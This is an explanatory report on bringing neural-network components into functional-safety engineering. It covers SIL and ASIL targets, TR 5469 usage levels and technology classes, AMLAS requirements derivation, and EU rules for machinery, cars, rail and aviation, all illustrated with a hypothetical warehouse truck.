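# AI components in safety-critical control systems: transparency, fault tolerance and functional safety standards

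## What functional safety requires and why learned components fit it badly

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with active protection, meaning equipment that detects a dangerous situation and responds to it through electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It includes a pressure sensor that shuts a valve before a tank bursts, but not the tank's thick wall, although the wall also protects people. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, draws this boundary. The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and whose current edition dates from 2010. Many industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61511 for process plants. Aviation follows a separate family of standards with the same purpose.

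A hypothetical driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. It is a cyber-physical system, meaning that computers sense and act on physical equipment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving mass of the truck. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The truck's safety function is to detect a person in its path and brake. Its safe state is standstill, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight. Each time somebody steps into the path there is a demand, an occasion on which the safety function has to act. The truck detects people with a camera and a neural network. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from data, through machine learning, rather than from rules written by a programmer.

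### Random and systematic failures

A safety function can fail because of a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation or disturbance, as when a solder joint cracks or radiation flips a bit in memory. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate across many identical parts and use it in calculations. Systematic failures have a definite cause in design, data or procedure, such as a misread requirement or a fault in a software tool, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers have to correct the design or procedure, because an identical replacement part would fail in the same way.

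According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety, engineers worried mainly about random failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware, and shifted their attention to systematic failures when software arrived. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report word for word as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

IEC 61508 has a different remedy for each kind of failure. For random hardware failures, it sets numerical targets. If a safety function is needed more than about once a year, or runs continuously, the target limits its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function can no longer do its job. Four bands of this frequency define the safety integrity levels (SILs). The second column of the table lists the bands given by Lundteigen, and the third converts their upper limits into years of continuous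 operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) | Upper limit as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |

For a simple chain of sensor, computer and brake, an engineer adds up the dangerous failure rates of the parts, allows for the faults that built-in checks catch in time, and compares the total with the band.

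Software does not wear out, so there is no such rate to add. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, prescribes how much rigour developers must apply to keep mistakes out. Its tables rate each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. In a late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must justify the omission and agree it with the assessor. That draft makes no recommendation on formal (mathematically precise) methods for writing the requirements at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. Assessors must also be more independent at higher SILs. According to the 61508 Association's guide for software assessors, CASS (2023), an independent person may do the assessment at SIL 1, but SIL 2 requires an independent department and SIL 3 and 4 an independent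 organisation.

A "SIL 2" label therefore means two different things, a calculated failure rate for the hardware and a documented way of working for the software, and no formula connects them. IEC conceded in a note to the draft that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity.

### The automotive scale

ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the most demanding. The development team rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are probably fatal. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and describes how easily the driver or other people could still avoid the harm; C3 means it would be difficult or impossible.

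The standard gives the result as a table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Suppose a fault turns the steering wheel without driver input at motorway speed. With S3, E4 and C3, the total is 10 and the steering function must meet ASIL D. If the same fault could occur only while parking at walking pace, severity might fall to S1, and the total of 8 would give ASIL B. An event with a class of zero on any scale, such as S0 for a failure that injures nobody, gets no ASIL.

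*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, treats ASIL as the automotive counterpart of SIL. The levels do not convert one to one, though. In ASIL, controllability gives credit for an alert driver, and a driverless car loses most of that credit.

### How developers train a network

A neural network is a large formula. In the truck, its input is an image, represented as a long list of pixel brightness values, and its output is a score between 0 and 1 for "person in the path". Between them are layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum to the next layer, or passes zero if the sum is negative. Developers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but not the weights, of which there may be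 millions.

The weights come from training. Developers collect images and have people label each one, with y = 1 if somebody is in the path and y = 0 if not. They also pick a loss function, a measure of how wrong a score is. A common choice is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the network's score. If there is a person in the image and the score is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the score is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program starts from random weights, computes the average loss over a small batch of images, and works out by calculus how that loss would change with each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

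w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. The program goes through the whole collection many times, usually until the loss on a separate set of images stops falling. Machine-learning engineers call this check "validation". In functional safety the same word means showing that the finished system meets its safety requirements, a clash that has confused enough people for TR 5469 to include a note on it.

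Finally, the developers freeze the weights, measure the network's accuracy on a third set of images not used in training, and choose the score above which the truck brakes. They don't write a rule describing what a person looks like at any stage of this process.

The frozen network is normally deterministic, so the same image produces the same score every time. Its errors are therefore systematic failures in the strict sense, though they can look random because nobody can predict which images will cause them.

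### The assumptions that training breaks

Software work under IEC 61508 begins with written safety requirements. For the more demanding levels, CASS directs assessors to look for evidence that these are complete, unambiguous and testable. A trained network has no such document, and the choice of training images and the loss function take its place. "Detect every pedestrian" is easy to write, but TR 5469 gives the awkward case of a person in a wheelchair, and a warehouse would add people kneeling to pick up a dropped box or standing half behind a rack. A list of such cases has no natural end. IEC 61496, a standard for protective sensors on machinery, partly avoids this difficulty by breaking person detection down into measurable functions, such as whether a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance. According to TR 5469, developers can use this kind of requirement with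 any underlying technology, including AI.

The next assumption is traceability. An assessor following CASS should be able to trace any piece of code, design or test back to a safety requirement. In the truck, this works for the program that carries out the multiplications, which is ordinary software, but not for the weights, which hold nearly everything that matters for telling a person from a pallet. Nobody can identify which weights deal with wheelchairs. Conventional design also gives each identified risk its own countermeasure, and engineers try to keep the countermeasures from interfering with each other so that they can test them separately. But if the truck's developers add a few thousand wheelchair images and retrain the network, any weight may change, and the network may become worse at detecting people who are kneeling.

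Testing is also much less effective for neural networks, for a related reason. The structure of a conventional program corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem. It has one branch for the overloaded truck and another for the empty one, and a tester can make sure that the tests exercise both. A network runs essentially the same sequence of multiplications for every image, so a single photograph executes nearly all of its code, and the tester learns almost nothing from that coverage. The tester also cannot safely assume that the network will treat similar inputs similarly, because researchers have repeatedly changed a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people do not notice.

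Learned components can also fail without warning. A conventional program can reject an input outside its specified range, and a broken sensor often reveals itself with an impossible reading. A plain classification network returns a score for any image of the right size, including images unlike anything in its training data, and the score may be close to certainty even when it is wrong. New lighting, a replacement camera or a change of season can make images differ from those the developers collected, and the system gives no warning of this unless someone has built a check for it.

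These objections apply to AI models that are too complex for engineers to analyse and check, and networks that interpret images are the typical example. TR 5469 allows engineers to follow the existing standards when they set the parameters of a simple model by hand, or when they can analyse and check what a learning algorithm produced.

### Transparency and explainability

TR 5469 distinguishes transparency from explainability, although people often use the terms interchangeably when they describe the problem as a network's lack of transparency. A system is transparent to the extent that the people concerned can get appropriate information about its internal processes, and explainable to the extent that it can express the important factors behind a result in a form that humans understand.

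A system can be transparent without being explainable, or the reverse. If the truck's supplier hands over the network's architecture, training records and weights, the assessor has a great deal of transparency but may still be unable to tell why the network missed a man in a grey coat. Another supplier might keep the weights secret but provide a picture that highlights the parts of the image that most affected the score. This gives the assessor a kind of explanation but little transparency. The explanation may also be wrong, since the report warns that an account of a decision can be clear and coherent yet inaccurate or incomplete. In a safety assessment, a clear but wrong explanation is more dangerous than a muddled one, which would at least prompt the assessor to ask more questions.

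Authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, for example, list "explainability/interpretability" as a single property. Before accepting a supplier's claim of either, it is worth checking which definition the supplier uses.

### What the standards said about AI

Engineers had a similar dispute over programmable controllers. Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, and many specialists doubted that the controllers should be trusted to replace them. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that changes might introduce new ones. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer these objections. The precedent is only partly encouraging for learned components, because much of the answer was to make people write programs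 that others could read and check, and that remedy isn't available for a component with a few million weights.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of techniques for software architecture. In the 1997 IEC draft, the same entry is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports the same ratings for the 2010 edition.

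This entry's "not recommended" rating leaves room for a developer who can justify the technique and persuade the assessor, so Lundteigen's statement that the 2010 edition does not permit AI is stronger than the wording supports. The entry's title also refers only to AI as a means of correcting faults, and the entries on either side of it, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, are other ways for a system to cope with faults. The table has no entry for a network that carries out the safety function itself. The AI entry is under review for a future edition.

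The rest of the standard is a greater obstacle than this one line. Lundteigen names four properties that software should have under IEC 61508-3 but that are hard to show for a trained system: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, reaches a compatible view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It finds AI methods so unlike those in the safety standards that developers will have to use other kinds of safety argument to close the gap.

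In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki examined which of the software methods that this car safety standard prescribes still made sense for machine learning. Some applied unchanged and others needed adaptation, but many presupposed a program written as a sequence of instructions. The researchers proposed that the standard state the purpose of each method, so that developers could achieve it by other means. They also saw a conflict with "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can divide a system into parts with separate functions. In 2025, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues still cited the analysis in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* in arguing that conventional standards had failed to address the peculiarities of machine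 learning.

TR 5469 contains a comparable exercise for IEC 61508-3, with much the same dividing line. Rules on programming languages and coding style suit the general-purpose libraries that run a network, but the report calls them very difficult to apply to the trained model itself.

### The warehouse truck in numbers

A person enters the truck's path once an hour on average, which puts the safety function well inside the high-demand category. The target is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2. Let p be the probability that the network misses a person, in the sense that it fails to report them in time for the truck to stop. Then

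dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × p = 1 × p,

and the target requires p < 10⁻⁶. The network may miss fewer than one person in a million.

A network that detected 99% of people would do well in many applications, but in this truck it would fail once every hundred hours, 10,000 times the tolerable rate. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues draw the same contrast for the most critical systems, where the tolerable rate is around one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours, or roughly 114,000 years.

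The calculation simplifies in three ways. It counts every missed person as a dangerous failure, although many would step aside. It gives the network the whole failure allowance, leaving none for the camera, the computer or the brakes. Most seriously, it applies a hardware target to a model's misses. The numerical target in IEC 61508 is for random hardware failures, while a network's misses are systematic and tend to cluster. If the network misses a worker because of their coat, it may do so every time that worker walks past, and whether such errors can be given a rate is disputed. The one-in-a-million figure is best read as a measure of how much the developers of such a truck would have to prove.

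## Deciding what the AI may do and which standards and laws apply

The warehouse truck needs a network that misses fewer than one person in a million only because its developers rely on the network alone to detect people. They could instead fit a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the area ahead, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and stops the truck if anything is too close. The camera network could then assist the scanner or do work unrelated to safety. The developers should decide the network's role before they collect training images, because that role determines how much they will have to prove about the network.

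ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a two-axis scheme for this decision. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function, and the technology class describes how well engineers know how to assure that kind of AI.

### Usage levels

TR 5469 has six usage levels. The table paraphrases the definitions in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition and gives an example of each level for the truck.

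| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-relevant system, and the function can make automated decisions | A network detects people and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-relevant system, but the function cannot make automated decisions | A network checks the camera lens for dirt and reports it |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | A language model writes part of the braking program |
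| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A language model writes part of a fault display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the truck early, and a scanner stops it |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A network reads pallet labels on a separate computer |

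Level A2 can be more demanding than it looks. If the truck relies on the dirt check to detect when its camera is obscured, missing a smear may be as dangerous as missing a person. A note in TR 5469 therefore allows the evaluation to vary with how much safety depends on the diagnostic.

The line between C and D is harder to draw. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the rate of demands on the safety function. If the network that reads pallet labels also chose the truck's route, it would influence how often the truck meets people and so would belong at level C, even if it ran on a separate computer.

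Researchers can disagree about where this line falls in real designs. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators, while an independent conventional system handles emergency shutdown. But operators who see the prediction may act before the shutdown system has to, or may hold back because the display looks reassuring. Either response would change the demand on the shutdown system, which is a good reason to call the design level C.

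KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, raised a different objection while TR 5469 was still a draft. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN argued that the usage levels take no account of the actual risk from the whole system. A network that brakes a knee-high delivery robot and one that brakes a five-tonne truck are both at level A1. In practice the hazard analysis and the SIL account for that risk, so a useful description of a design gives both the usage level and the SIL, such as "A1, SIL 2". The objection still partly holds, because TR 5469's table has no column for the SIL and does not specify how much more evidence SIL 3 requires than SIL 1.

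### Technology classes

Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing functional safety standards. An example might be a decision tree with a dozen branches, which a reviewer can read and check like any other program. Class II AI needs requirements and methods beyond the existing standards, and engineers can identify enough of these to make up for what the standards lack, which they cannot do for class III.

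Each element of a design has its own class. The software libraries that run a network can be class I, while TR 5469 describes the deep learning model as more likely to be class II or III.

Combining the two axes gives a short set of rules:

- At levels A1 to C, class I follows the risk reduction concepts of the existing standards.
- At levels A1 to C, class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers build from the existing standards and additional measures suited to the usage level.
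- At levels A1 to C, class III has no known set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- At level D, the existing concepts are enough for all three classes.

Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service, since at every other level training must finish during development.

For a neural network, nearly everything depends on whether the developers can justify class II. TR 5469 outlines how to do this. The developers divide the model's creation and operation into three stages: acquiring the data, inducing knowledge from it (which includes training), and processing new inputs. For each stage they choose desirable properties, then methods to achieve them, and then acceptance criteria, possibly with numerical thresholds. Finally, they must argue that meeting the criteria makes the risk acceptable under a general principle such as ALARP,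 which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

For the truck, one desirable property of the data might be that it covers every posture people adopt in the warehouse. The method might be to stage and photograph a list of postures, and the criterion might be a minimum number of images of each. The weak point is the last step, which is to infer from 2,000 images of people kneeling that the truck is safe enough around people who kneel. If nobody can justify that inference convincingly, the network is class III, however carefully the developers did everything else.

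The class therefore depends on the available methods as well as on the model. TR 5469's assessment of class III applies only as of its publication in January 2024, and a class III network could move to class II if someone finds a better way to verify it. Two assessors could also reasonably place the same network in different classes today. TR 5469 presents the whole scheme as an example and contains no test to settle such a disagreement.

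### Three designs for the warehouse truck

In the first design, only the camera network detects people. It is at level A1. The developers must justify class II for it and then show that the complete chain of camera, computer, network and brakes meets the SIL 2 target.

The second design adds the laser scanner. The network detects people further ahead and slows the truck, and the scanner stops the truck if a person still comes too close. TR 5469 classifies this kind of extra risk reduction as level C, provided that the risk stays acceptable if the AI fails.

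That proviso is easy to break in a spreadsheet. Somebody enters the truck's path once an hour. Suppose the network notices 99% of them early enough that the scanner never has to act, and that the scanner fails to stop the truck with probability s when it is needed. If the two fail independently of each other, then

dangerous failures per hour = 1 × 0.01 × s,

and the target of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows s to be as high as 10⁻⁴. The network appears to have made the scanner's job a hundred times easier, and a cheaper scanner might do. But a developer who uses the factor of 0.01 in this way has made the network's performance critical to the acceptable risk. The network is then part of the safety function, and the design is back at level A1. To stay at level C, the developers have to set the factor to 1 and show that the scanner, its controller and the brakes meet the whole target alone.

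The network could also increase the risk. If the truck drives faster whenever the network classifies an aisle as empty, the scanner may have to stop it from a higher speed, which takes a longer braking distance. The scanner's protective zone must be long enough for the highest speed the network can cause.

In the third design, the scanner again protects people, and the network only reads pallet labels for the stock records. The network is at level D. For safety, the developers have to show that it cannot interfere with the safety function, but not that it reads labels correctly. If both functions share a computer, a label-reading program that takes up all the processor time could delay the braking signal. TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors, which are software barriers that confine a program to its own share of a machine.

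| | Network alone | Network beside scanner | Network segregated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage level | A1 | C | D |
| Must meet the SIL 2 target | Camera, computer, network, brakes | Scanner, its controller, brakes | Scanner, its controller, brakes |
| Main thing to prove about the network | It detects people dependably enough | Its failures cannot make the risk unacceptable | It cannot disturb the safety function |
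| May learn in service | No | No | Yes |

The second design raises a problem with the table in TR 5469. Read strictly, the table offers no way to use a class III network even at level C, where the developers claim no credit for it. That seems too severe if the scanner meets the target by itself, since a warehouse would have to go without a warning system that might prevent some injuries. One defensible reading is that the developers can claim no credit for the network reducing risk but must still analyse how it could increase risk. An assessor may not accept this reading, so it is worth asking the assessor early.

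Most developers would choose the second or third design if they were free to. The first becomes attractive when the conventional device cannot do the job. A typical scanner measures in one horizontal plane near the floor, so it may miss an arm reaching down from a rack, and it cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. At road speeds, there may be no conventional device that detects pedestrians well enough. Even then, developers can lower the usage level by putting a simpler controller or a filter around the learned controller.

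### Law, standards and guidance

The documents that apply to these designs are not equally binding. A law binds everyone who sells or uses the product in its territory, while a standard binds only where a law, a contract or a certificate calls for it. In the EU, though, manufacturers have a strong reason to follow standards cited in the Official Journal, because products that follow them are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Technical specifications (TS) and publicly available specifications (PAS) are early forms of standard, issued when a committee is not ready to publish a full one. A technical report, such as TR 5469, gives guidance but contains no requirements, so nobody can meaningfully certify a product as complying with it.

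### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 makes the technology classes, previously guidance, part of a standard. The committee circulated a draft of part 1, the general requirements, in February 2025, and national committees voted on it until May, according to CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft's scope clause, which BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* also reproduces, covers class I software, as well as class II software in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion specification. It excludes class III software.

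According to a note to the same clause, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. This could mislead buyers, because a supplier could truthfully advertise a "SIL 2" computer running a person-detection network even though the SIL covers only the hardware. An assessor should ask which parts of the system the SIL covers.

The draft also explains how software can have a SIL when its failures are systematic. According to the introduction, engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but they may treat the target failure measure as achieved if they have met every requirement of the standard. Decades of industrial experience support this assumption for conventional software, but for a class II network it would rest largely on the requirements in TS 22440, which have much less experience behind them.

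Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The edition was still in development in the middle of that month, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains in force until then. IEC (2026) describes the scope of the final part 1 as including a "clarification" on AI, and the related requirements as limited to the hazard and risk analysis, together with references to external guidance. This description fits the 2025 draft but does not repeat its rule on classes I and II, so developers should check the published text before relying on that rule.

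Part 4 now defines the three software technology classes and introduces "tool impact classes" for software that engineers use during development (IEC, 2026). Part 3, on software, adds requirements for these tools and an annex of guidance on data-driven systems (IEC, 2026). The tool changes may affect more projects than the technology class definitions, since a company that would never use a neural network to control the brakes may well use a language model to write the braking program.

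TS 22440 has three parts. According to DIN, the German standards institute, part 1 sets requirements for three situations: AI within a safety function, a conventional safety function that keeps an AI system safe, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and part 3 gives example applications. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 on 11 April 2026. In October the hydrogen researchers still described TS 22440 as a committee draft, and a technical specification normally needs another vote after that stage.

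IEC may publish the third edition before TS 22440 is ready. If the draft's rule is still in place, the third edition will cover a class II network only in combination with TS 22440, which will not yet be available. A developer with such a network could work from TR 5469 and the committee drafts, and agree the approach with the assessor in writing, but could not properly claim conformity.

### Cars

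Three ISO documents cover different aspects of the safety of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 deals with random hardware faults and systematic faults. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it leaves out hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers these functional insufficiencies, which matter most in systems with complex sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement). ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI itself.

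The same accident can involve three standards. ISO 26262 applies if a broken cable cuts off a car's camera image. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as when the camera is intact but low sun washes out the image of a pedestrian. If the network misses wheelchair users because the training images contained hardly any, that is also a functional insufficiency, and ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to look for its cause in the data.

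ISO/PAS 8800 depends on the other two for the safety of the whole vehicle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's remaining charge, explains that developers first derive safety requirements for the vehicle function under ISO 26262, and also under ISO 21448 if the function uses complex sensors. They then allocate the AI-related requirements to an "AI system", which contains one or more AI components. From there, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI's whole life cycle. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, its scope includes the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures against failures, verification and validation, and the evidence for a safety argument.

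A further document, ISO/TS 5083, covers vehicles that drive themselves under some conditions (SAE levels 3 and 4). It extends the principles of ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback. Many ASIL ratings assume that a driver can act to avoid harm when something fails (controllability), and ISO/TS 5083 partly addresses the loss of that assumption.

None of these documents is law. EU law requires type approval, in which a public authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A manufacturer can use the ISO standards as evidence, but an ISO 26262 certificate does not replace the approval.

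### Railways

Railway engineers have taken the most cautious position. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, lists AI and machine learning in its table of architecture techniques. In April 2026 the standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part. The draft adds notes and guidance but no new technical requirements, because the drafters consider standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems too immature to justify less restrictive provisions.

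The draft identifies four "hard" problems of machine learning in software architecture, meaning problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving with existing techniques or those now under development. The first is to ensure that training data are complete and accurate enough. The second is to verify the trained software, since engineers cannot analyse its structure. The third is to check that the model has learned the correct function, even though machine learning was used to handle cases that nobody had specified. The fourth concerns adversarial attacks and missing causality. If the draft is right, a neural network in a railway safety function would be class III in TR 5469's classification, and extra process would not make it class II for now.

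The amendment is more open to AI during development. It clarifies that the table of architecture techniques does not apply directly to support tools, and it discusses generative AI for writing code, test cases and documentation. Developers who use generative AI should record the versions of models and data that change over time, or keep local copies, so that they can reproduce their results years later. Consultation closed in June 2026 and publication is planned for April 2027.

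### Aircraft

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 is the binding law for civil aviation in the EU, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft under it. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which is a consultation document and is not legally binding. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

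EASA classifies AI by how authority is shared between people and machines, whereas the usage levels in TR 5469 classify it by its relation to a safety function. In EASA's concept papers, which are guidance, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with one, and level 3 is advanced automation. NPA 2025-07 concentrates on levels 1 and 2. The two classifications do not always match. A network that recommends a landing path to a pilot is only assisting, but if the pilot has no other way to check the path in fog, safety depends on the network almost as much as if it were flying the aircraft. A developer who wants to reuse evidence from one sector in another therefore cannot simply translate the levels.

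Aviation also relies on industry standards for developing systems. For conventional airborne software, authorities accept DO-178C as a means of showing compliance. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE set up a joint effort to write a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Even after the two organisations agree on the text, developers cannot treat it as an accepted route to certification until an authority such as EASA recognises it.

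### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The warehouse truck is machinery, so a manufacturer who sells it in the EU has to comply with Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, has to take part in assessing safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer cannot declare compliance without this assessment. The same applies to a self-evolving system that is built into the machine and performs a safety function.

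The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The truck's developers freeze the network's weights before delivery, so they could argue that it does not evolve. But its behaviour did evolve during training, and the opacity and dependence on data that make such components risky are the same whether or not training continues. A manufacturer who chooses the first design would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading and skip the notified body. In the third design the network has no safety function, so the clause should not apply to it. Whether the clause applies to the second design is debatable. The manufacturer's best evidence that it does not would be the level C analysis, which shows that safety does not depend on the network.

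The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is also binding law. It imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, including many safety components, on matters such as data governance and human oversight. These were to apply to machinery as well, until the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also changes the Machinery Regulation and the aviation regulation, as A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, and took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates for the high-risk rules are these:

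| AI system | High-risk rules of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including some in critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products under the product safety laws in Annex I, section A, such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems embedded in machinery, such as the warehouse truck | Not directly applicable |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two dates, and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) confirms that AI in machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The August 2028 date for AI embedded in products generally does not apply to the truck. Cars, trains and aircraft were never in section A, but the EU has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

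The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an August 2026 opinion article in Social Europe, criticises the gap until then. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. According to the article, the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those the amendment removed, and voluntary standards cannot fill the gap.

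The criticism is right about data governance, on which the Machinery Regulation has no comparable rules, but it is less fair about records. The regulation requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and manufacturers to keep that data for a year. It also requires that such systems cannot take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at all times. These duties apply to the forklift in the article only if a frozen network counts as self-evolving. A manufacturer designing a truck now would still benefit from building in the recording, since the delegated act may require it within the truck's working life and investigators will want the data after any accident.

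## Turning a hazard into requirements for the model and its data

A truck that relies on its camera network alone must miss fewer than one person in a million. The network's developers cannot use this figure directly, because it applies to whole encounters with people, whereas they train and test on single images. They also need to know which lighting, clothing and postures the figure covers, and which images to collect.

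AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for turning a hazard into requirements for the model and its data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages.

| Stage | What the team does | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements fall to the learned component | Report a person in the path early enough to stop |
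| 2. Requirements | Translates these into measurable performance and robustness | Largest acceptable share of missed people, in stated lighting and postures |
| 3. Data management | Sets data requirements and gathers three separate datasets | Images for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, selects one and logs the reasons | Choose the score above which the truck brakes |
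| 5. Verification | Tests the selected model independently, on data the developers have not seen | Scenes with people half hidden by racks |
| 6. Deployment | Repeats tests on the real hardware and plans monitoring | Run the network on the truck's own computer |

If the network fails in stage 5, the team may have to collect more data or rethink the requirements. Each stage also produces part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence in total.

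AMLAS starts from the hazard analysis of the whole system and assumes that it is correct. This assumption failed for a prostate cancer decision-support system mentioned in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Clinical use revealed hazards missed during design, such as a correct diagnosis with an incompletely marked tissue map, and the team had to return to stage 1.

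### From the truck to single frames

Suppose the truck travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² without shedding its load. It needs v²/2a = 2 m to stop. The computer and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the network needs another 0.3 seconds to process three frames at ten frames per second. The truck covers 1.2 m in that time, so the network has to start detecting people at least 3.2 m away. If somebody steps out from behind a rack 2 m ahead, even a perfect network cannot prevent a collision, so the developers need a different measure, such as a lower speed near the ends of racks.

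Few developers would try to show that a network misses only one person in a million. Developers could instead add a second channel, such as a radar that also detects people and can stop the truck by itself. If each channel misses one person in a thousand, the probability that both miss the same person is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, but only if the two fail independently, which is hard to establish.

The network's share is now one miss per thousand encounters. Suppose it misses a person in 10% of single frames, and the truck brakes if any of the three frames shows a person. The probability of three misses is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so the network appears good enough. This result again assumes independence, this time between misses in different frames.

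The braking rule also affects false alarms. If the network reports a nonexistent person in 1% of frames, a truck that brakes on any single report will make about six false stops a minute. Requiring detections in two out of three frames would reduce false stops, but it would raise the probability of missing a person from 0.1% to 2.8%, even if misses are independent from frame to frame.

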